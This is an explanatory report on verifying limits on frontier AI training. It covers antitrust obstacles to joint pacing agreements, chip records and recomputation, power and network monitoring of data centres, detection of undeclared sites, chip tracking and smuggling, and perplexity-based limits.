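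Critics outside government are suspicious as well. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust waiver "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their criticism is fair for safety research and testing, much of which is already lawful. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a joint limit on pace does need antitrust protection, so the request makes sense if the companies want such a limit.

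Altman and Amodei disagree less than the lawsuit makes it seem, because safety work can begin without an exemption, while a common speed limit probably requires one. Whether the leaders can fairly be accused of "moat-digging", or trying to keep smaller rivals out, depends on the terms. A cap that binds only the most capable models would let smaller rivals catch up. Expensive requirements for every developer would hold smaller rivals back, and so would a broad exemption that let the leaders decide who may rent chips.

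Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would be useful for plans to set testing standards, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued even if the companies had obtained one.

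Government-supervised talks have a similar weakness. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged their scheme to prop up prices, and the Supreme Court replied that officials cannot grant immunity that Congress has not authorised. The president's signature on the White House accord therefore does not by itself give its signatories antitrust protection. Their promise to meet regularly and set standards still looks fairly safe, because the accord does not limit anyone's pace.

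The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows something closer to what Amodei describes. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, the attorney general must find that no method less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and companies that follow the agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. No one has tested whether it could cover an agreement to develop a technology more slowly, and the administration would have to want such an agreement.

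A rule imposed by law avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. They may also lobby for the rule together, since Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s protect joint appeals to government. One expert in the Chamber's survey prefers this route, arguing that the leading developers have already shown they will not put safety first. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's second essay would also be imposed by law.

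An American exemption would not protect the companies from European law. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and it applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect the European market. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had not fixed any prices. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. European law allows a restriction that brings technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. This leaves more explicit room for safety arguments than American law does, but a cap shared by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last condition.

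## Checking what known data centres are computing

Someone has to check that developers keep to a limit on training, whether it comes from a law or a lawful agreement. In a known data centre, monitors need to establish that reported training runs happened as described and that the remaining chips did no unreported training. Much of the work on this starts from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which is named after a DeepMind language model.

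### Shavit's protocol

The protocol has four parts:

- *Chips keep records.* At random moments, a chip's built-in software stores a fingerprint of the piece of a model in its memory. The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short string computed from the data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash and compare, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
- *The developer keeps an account of each run.* It saves the training code, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the model at intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of all this, which commit it to one version of events without revealing the contents.
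- *Inspectors have parts of the run recomputed.* They choose some stretches of training, and the developer loads the real data into a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with what the chip recorded. It has no permanent storage or outside connection, and it outputs only "passed" or "failed".
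- *Someone keeps track of the chips.* Inspectors choose chips at random from a list and visit them to read their records. They can't choose a chip that is missing from the list, so the protocol gives no assurance about undeclared sites.

A record that matches no reported run is evidence of an unreported run. Once a developer's account of a run has passed inspection, inspectors can also use it to check compliance with other rules, such as those on what data the developer used. The developer has to cooperate throughout, much as states cooperate with nuclear inspectors.

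### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer has C chips and uses n of them for a forbidden run. If a chip makes f records a day on average, its chance of holding at least one after T days is 1 − e^(−fT). The chance that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is therefore

q = (n / C) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

All of s inspections miss the run with probability (1 − q)^s. To catch it with probability p, inspectors need

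s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

A 30-day training run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed needs about 9,600 H100s, or 0.57% of a fleet of 1.7 million, the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. If each chip makes a record every ten days on average, 95% of the run's chips hold one by the end of the run, so q, the share of the fleet holding such a record, is 0.54%. Inspectors then need to check about 430 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run, or about 850 for a 99% chance.

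| Size of a 30-day run (FLOP) | Chips to inspect in a fleet of 1.7 million | Chips to inspect among 20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 4,300 | 50,000 |
| 10^25 | 430 | 5,000 |
| 10^26 | 42 | 500 |

The last column uses roughly the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. Even with that many chips, a few thousand inspections a month would probably catch a run of 10^25 FLOP, but each tenfold cut in the threshold requires ten times as many inspections. Shavit also shows that using fewer chips for longer barely lowers the chance of detection, because the inspectors come back every month.

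The statistics are favourable, but the formula holds only if every record is genuine. The harder requirement is therefore a chip whose records its owner cannot alter.

### Recomputing a run

Repeating a computation on a different chip may not give exactly the same result. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of this problem, notes that these small differences can build up over a training run until the repeated run yields a noticeably different model. A check on Shavit's neutral cluster therefore has to accept a result that is only close to the original, which makes a pass less conclusive.

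*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how their company, Gensyn, removed the differences for one small model by fixing the order of every addition, the random numbers and the order of the training data. Anyone can now repeat any training step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. Repeating the whole run would take one machine far too long, so volunteers each check a few steps.

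The model has 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and Gensyn published all its data and code. A frontier developer would want to keep its own secret, so its run would need the neutral cluster. Fixing the order of additions also slows training.

Two other systems reduce the work of an audit or the information it exposes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) recomputes only selected stretches of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Sealed records of how much each step changed the model help determine which stretches to repeat. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The auditor doesn't learn the model's weights or training data, and nobody has to rerun the training. Shavit thought such proofs were too slow for long stretches of training, but *zkLLMPoT* avoids this problem by proving only how well the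 finished model does on the auditor's test. That could support a rule about capabilities, but it doesn't show how much computation was used to train the model.

Sampling can easily miss a few altered training examples, but it is good at catching large lies, such as a run ten times the reported size, and those matter more for a slowdown.

### Six layers of checks

Recomputation can confirm what a developer reports, but it can't show that nothing else ran. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide the task into four parts: checking that work was reported accurately, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no unreported work, and that there are no hidden data centres. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. One layer is inside the chips, two use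 external devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

The table covers these layers and the parts of Shavit's protocol. Most of the times come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to frontier development. The figure for network taps comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026).

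| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | State today | Time or effort to build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips | Who owns the chips and where they are | Locations of data centres | Technically simple, but millions of chips are already in use | Under a year |
| Weight records on chips | Which models a chip has held | Hashes | Proposed | 1 to 5 years |
| Recomputing parts of a run | That a run happened as reported | Everything to the neutral cluster, pass or fail to inspectors | Works for a small public model | 1 to 3 years |
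| Secure chips that log their work | The programs, data and models used | Little, if the security holds | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | At least 2 years, then over a year to replace most old chips |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the reported work | Hashes, and later some data inside a secure facility | Designed | For a demonstration device, about what a small team costs for a few months |
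| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training | Possibly a model's design, if the sensor is fast | Tests on single chips and in simulation | No estimate |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Any kind of breach | Whatever staff or spies pass on | Usable now | Little preparation |

Scher and Thiergart first published their estimates in November 2024, so the two years they estimated for secure chips have passed. Some of the technology exists. Nvidia sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. But Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions, and Scher and Thiergart want protection against the most capable states, including ones willing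 to spend billions of dollars to get around the rules.

A faster route is to enclose an existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a version that can prove where the chip is, and another year to produce it in quantity and fit it to chips already in use.

Several imperfect layers can give strong assurance together. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 98% of violations. The real figure would be lower, because the layers share weak points. Network taps and sensors, for example, both need neutral clusters to analyse their data, and few if any suitable ones exist.

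The layers that rely on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how often they would work. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after 14 years.

### Telling training from inference by power use

Inference runs data forward through a model. Training also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly. When thousands of chips train together, they also stop to exchange results, and the whole cluster's power use falls and rises about once a second.

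Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these patterns in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, taking the readings once a second. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, missing about 1% of training and wrongly flagging about 3% of other work. When they disguised the training in ways the classifier had not seen before, detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases. But when training was spread over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it even in disguise, which is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of chips.

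But the data centre's owner controls the software that reports these readings, so they are only trustworthy if the chip protects them from tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. Another 680 recordings contained disguised training. The classifier detected at least 99% of three kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, but only 48 to 88% of the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

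A classifier of this sort has to learn what training looks like, including disguises nobody has thought of yet. The monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead learns only what the permitted work looks like on a particular chip and flags everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also found all 188 hidden episodes in a day of testing, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

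This result depends on the quality of the monitor's recordings of permitted work. With incomplete recordings, the monitor sometimes raised the alarm almost constantly, which would at least alert inspectors to a problem, but with contaminated ones it could miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording closely. False alarms are another limitation. If each monitor raised one every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 1,100 an hour, though the 8.8-hour figure is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. A real training run would set off thousands of monitors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has shown how well that works.

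A single power meter for the whole building would need much less equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second and looks for the rhythm in power use that training produces. From five minutes of data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. At that rate, a site doing no training would set it off about three times a day. Combining a whole day's readings cut the false alarms to about 0.1% and caught 87% of the runs that used the best disguise they found. In small tests, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed for the same result.

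All the power data came from a simulation, and its model of inference was not based on measured data. The detector also responds to any regular rhythm, and some ordinary inference may have one.

Power use is a much weaker guide to how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, none of which an outside meter can measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers tested this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at the reported kind of arithmetic. If inspectors could also rerun the reported work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, it would still leave room for 10^25 FLOP of hidden work in about three weeks.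 Power meters could help verify a ban on all training at a site, but a cap in FLOP needs some other way of counting.

### Reading the network

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute hashes of everything that passes through. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and ask for the matching data, which the developer would send to a secure facility. The arithmetic resembles Shavit's. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

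The device is meant for parties that don't trust each other's hardware. A passive splitter in the optical cable shows the developer everything that goes to the inspectors, so the developer can confirm that they receive only hashes. The design would make it hard to get the results of unreported work out of the building, but would not stop the work itself. It assumes that guards or cameras rule out any other connections.

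Taps between the chips would show the computation more directly, but confirming from the traffic they record that a cluster ran only the reported work is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Large training runs need very fast connections, and MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report suggests that capping the speed of connections between groups of chips could itself limit the size of a run. It warns that better methods of training across distant sites would weaken such a cap.

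### When training looks like inference

The experiments with current sensors used fine-tuning, and the simulated meter looked for chips that all train in step, but reinforcement learning works differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, reports that most of the time goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, not updating its weights. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which a small group of machines did the updates while a larger group only produced attempts. A perfect classifier would correctly label most of those machines as doing inference, even though they were part of a training run.

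This weakens several methods. Monitors who checked the power use of a random sample of chips would mostly find inference, so they would have to cover every chip or know which ones do the updates. Chips designed to be incapable of training, which MIRI suggests as a safeguard, could still generate the attempts. A rule that counts only the computation spent on updates would miss most of the computation in the run.

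Reinforcement learning still differs from serving customers in some ways. In the Mellum2 run, the training machines sent new weights to the others after updates, whereas a chip that serves customers can keep the same model for weeks. A tap between the chips might detect these transfers, though none of the 2026 experiments tried this. Shavit's weight records might also help, because a chip holds a model's weights whether it is training or generating, and weights from the middle of a run would match no finished model. Recomputation is also possible if the developer stores every attempt and its score in the order the trainer used them, but Shavit singled out reinforcement learning as a case where repeating a run is difficult.

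*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. Inspectors could instead check whom the inference is for. Under the halt that Lifland and colleagues describe, all of a company's computing power would go to outside customers, so every answer a chip generated should match a request from outside. Taps at the edge of the data centre could help check this without having to recognize training. A rule that allowed some reinforcement learning would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to measure how much of the generated output was fed back into a model.

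## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

The checks in a known data centre cover only the chips inside it. A developer or government that wanted to break a limit on training could use chips somewhere else, so monitors also need some assurance that no large site is missing from their list. How much assurance they can get depends mainly on the site's size. Satellites can probably find a site with 10,000 AI chips if nobody has tried to hide it, but a few hundred chips would be enough to break the strictest proposed limits.

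### Three tasks for monitors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that monitors must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. They divide this into three sub-problems:

- *Preventing escape from the control regime.* No monitored data centre breaks the rules.
- *Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition.* Every newly made chip goes to a monitored data centre.
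- *Detecting hidden capacity.* Monitors find any existing chips that their owners failed to declare when the agreement began.

They then ask what happens to each as a violation comes to need fewer chips, for instance because training methods have improved.

As the number of chips needed to break the rule falls, preventing escape becomes more expensive, because more owners have enough chips to matter. It doesn't become much harder in principle, since monitors watch each chip and can have a site's power cut off if they can't tell what the site is doing. Preventing acquisition also still works fairly well while so few factories make AI chips, although a thief would need to steal fewer chips from a shipment. If the number needed fell very far, even a crude secret chip factory might be useful to a cheat. But such a factory would still be easier to find than a data centre with enough chips to break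 the rule, so hidden data centres would defeat the agreement first.

Smaller hidden data centres are harder to detect, because they give off weaker signals and more ordinary buildings look like them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them, and found that they pay more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding unknown ones. They don't conclude that researchers should switch to detection, since progress there may be harder.

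They are optimistic only about the technical feasibility of the other two tasks. They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, any of which could stop a country from admitting inspectors.

### What a public search has found

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which catalogues large AI data centres. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Its *Methodology* estimates that the catalogue covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The catalogue lists 96 sites, mostly in the United States. The largest by computing power, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

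People searching for undeclared data centres have had to keep up with rapid growth in total AI computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips, equal to roughly a tenth of the computing power that all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

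Epoch's researchers usually begin with a news story, a permit or a company announcement, then buy satellite images of the area. They look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they looked over Madison County, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

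They also use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They can then estimate the number of chips from the power, if they know or can guess which chips the owner buys.

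But the companies in the catalogue built openly. They applied for permits, and journalists wrote about them. Epoch also concentrates on the biggest sites and warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together have significant computing power. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to how many secret sites a search would find. A government that searched systematically would find more of the ordinary sites than Epoch has, but it would have fewer leads to a secret one.

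More chips can be traced through sales records than through images. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That bound is very loose, since a million H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, seven times as much as the largest publicly known training run.

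### How sites of different sizes look from outside

The table compares three sizes of site. The counts of data centres come from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), and most of the rest comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power draw | 10 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 0.1 megawatts |
| Usual cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary packaged air conditioning |
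| Where else such cooling is common | Very large buildings | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 43% of US commercial buildings |
| Data centres of at least this power | 335 to 1,325 | Somewhere between the other two counts | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Other users of as much steady power | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines | Large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses | Millions of businesses in the US alone |

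A data centre with 10,000 chips stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The mismatch mostly disappears at 1,000 chips, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

There are probably more lookalikes above 10 megawatts today than Pilz and Heim estimated in July 2023 (with 70% confidence intervals), because the industry has grown a great deal since. They estimated then that all the world's data centres together drew about 45 gigawatts. The 96 sites in Epoch's catalogue alone now have a capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling.

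The figure of 10,000 chips rests largely on one test. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which was built to recognize data centres in satellite images, found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence that small sites can't be detected, since a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size at which detection fails could be well below 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that an intelligence agency, or anyone who put in more effort, might find smaller sites.

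A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal when inspectors search a whole country. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, and a country has 200,000 buildings about the size of a data centre. Inspectors would have to check 2,000 false leads, perhaps to find one real site.

Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because its power use stays nearly flat while most commercial buildings use less at night. An electricity company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it would also have customers with similar loads who have nothing to do with AI, such as cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. The records are most useful for checking a building that already looks suspicious in satellite images, because the two signals are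 largely independent. Getting the records requires the electricity company's help, which a government breaking the agreement could block.

More efficient chips weaken both signals, because the same amount of computing needs less power and less cooling than it did a few years ago. An H100 in a standard Nvidia server uses about 1.3 kilowatts, by Pilz and Heim's figures. The Stargate data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has newer chips and uses about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch's estimates.

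Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same roofs and need permission to fly over. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion about a particular place, including one underground, but they have to be nearby. Monitoring internet traffic reveals little, because most of the communication in a training run stays inside the data centre.

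All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. They call this range very uncertain and say the question needs more research.

### What a site of each size could train

The next table takes the usual rate of 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP per H100 in 100 days and applies it to whole sites.

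| H100-equivalents at the site | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit in the main treaty proposals, which range up to 10^27. A site just large enough for satellites to find could perform about 35 times that much computation in 100 days. About 290 chips could reach the limit in the same time, and from above, a site that size would look like part of an ordinary commercial building.

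By the same arithmetic, if monitors relied on satellites alone, and these found every site of more than 10,000 chips but none smaller, the largest training run they could miss in a year would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is below the largest known run, so satellites could help enforce a cap near today's frontier, provided nobody hid a larger site. If a state could hide 100,000 chips, the figure would be ten times higher, and the hidden site could repeat the training run for xAI's Grok 4 in about 145 days. To enforce a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, monitors would need a way to locate chips that doesn't depend on finding buildings.

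### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from manufacture onwards, with a seriousness they compare to how countries treat nuclear materials. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to a registered data centre. The inspectors would then visit the data centre, count a random sample of the chips, and perhaps leave cameras to show whether anyone moved the rest. Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification can rely mainly on searching for secret data centres. They think the search may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, a more cautious figure than Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000.

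Tracking works equally well for large and small sites, but it has very little room for error when the limit is low. The 290 chips that could break a limit of 10^24 in 100 days are 0.0014% of the 20.2 million. For a limit of 10^26, the share is 0.14%.

Chips already sold are the hardest to trace, because nobody recorded where they went. If sales keep growing at the current rate, chips made before tracking began would fall to about 40% of the world's computing power after one year and 16% after two. This would make a high limit on training compute steadily easier to enforce, since a cheat would need a growing share of the old chips to keep up with the frontier. It would help much less with a low limit, because a few hundred old chips can still perform 10^24 FLOP until they wear out.

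Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips escape existing controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

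The estimate combines two approaches. One starts with the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts that total for false or overstated allegations, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each might sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both are uncertain. The first depends heavily on the assumption that investigators notice about 25% of smuggling. That figure is a guess based partly on how often they detect tax evasion, and the plausible range is 10 to 80%.

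One of the cases shows why knowing a chip's owner isn't enough. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its data centres. Epoch includes the missing 50,000 in its database, although courts have not ruled on most of the allegations recorded there. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress in December that some of its chips had ended up in China, but maintains that Nvidia did not know. He had previously said he was certain that nobody was smuggling them there, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Sales records alone will not support a low limit if the manufacturer can lose track of its chips.

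Customs records can show signs of chip smuggling, but not where the chips are. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

These losses happened under controls that China had not agreed to, and selling the smuggled chips is legal there. If China had joined a treaty and wanted to keep it, its police and customs officers would work with the monitors, so fewer chips should go missing. If a member government was itself cheating, the smuggling figures might be a better guide to how many chips would go missing.

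### Chips that report where they are

Monitors could also locate chips by timing their replies to a signal. A server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip uses a secret key to identify itself in its reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the signal must come from within 1,500 kilometres. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so several servers together can confirm that it is in the right region, though not necessarily in the right building. If a chip stops answering, inspectors have a reason to visit.

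The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state. These chips would be more useful against ordinary smugglers.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, company statements, or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. In November Congress was considering adding the bill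 to its annual defence act.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose the method and give it a year to impose the requirement. If the department chose inspections, they would have to be "periodic" but not necessarily unannounced, so an owner might have time to prepare. These objections are sensible, though Rehman notes that the department could act before the deadline. A larger problem for an international agreement is that the bill covers only chips outside the United States, so it would not help China check American companies.

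### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

People can reveal a site with no visible signature. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, like chip tracking, could work even if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters. They also suggest asking suppliers of other specialized data-centre equipment what they have delivered and to whom.

But smaller sites need fewer staff, so fewer people might report them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. With 20, it is 18%. In a state that punishes informers, the 1% is probably far too high. Far more than 200 people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the decisive defection still took over 14 years.

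Intelligence services can combine informers, intercepted messages and financial records with satellite images better than any public group can. Nobody can estimate from public information how small a site they could find, and that uncertainty may deter some cheating. But their findings are awkward to use in an agreement, because a government that accuses another of hiding a data centre may not want to reveal how it knows, and the accused government could then deny it.

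An inspection at short notice could settle such a dispute without exposing the source, if the agreement allowed inspectors to enter undeclared buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten list such inspections among the measures in existing proposals, but do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what the response to a discovery should be.

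## Choosing what to limit: computation, prediction error or time

Monitors can use chips, power cables and satellite images to estimate roughly how much computation a developer has done. The estimate is useful only if computation tracks the abilities a slowdown is meant to limit, and by late 2026 the leading developers were looking for a better measure. OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic replied that such limits could restrict the wrong models and make training more dangerous.

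### Measuring prediction

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Perplexity* measures how well those probabilities match the words that actually come next. If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. Because there are three words, the perplexity is the cube root of 64 (the inverse of 1/64), which is 4. This is as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would have a perplexity of 2.3, and a perfect one would have 1.

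Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the *loss*. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct word. In the example, the loss is 1.39 for the first model and 0.84 for the better model.

Comparing two companies' figures is harder. Models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 2 on a long word, but one treats it as one token and the other as two, their losses per token are 2 and 1. Dividing by the number of characters solves that problem, but the loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a published loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 0.237. The two models get similar scores on tests of ability, so the companies evidently use different scales.

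A lower perplexity doesn't always mean a more accurate model, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, a model that gives the correct answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 60% always favours the right answer, and its perplexity is 1.67. A model that gives the correct answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth favours the wrong answer a tenth of the time, yet its perplexity is only 1.11.

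### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. Working out what a program does helps a model predict its next line, for example, so better prediction tends to bring many abilities. He wants developers to compare perplexities and use them in shared safety standards. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives his other reasons. Perplexity doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do, it may signal abilities nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

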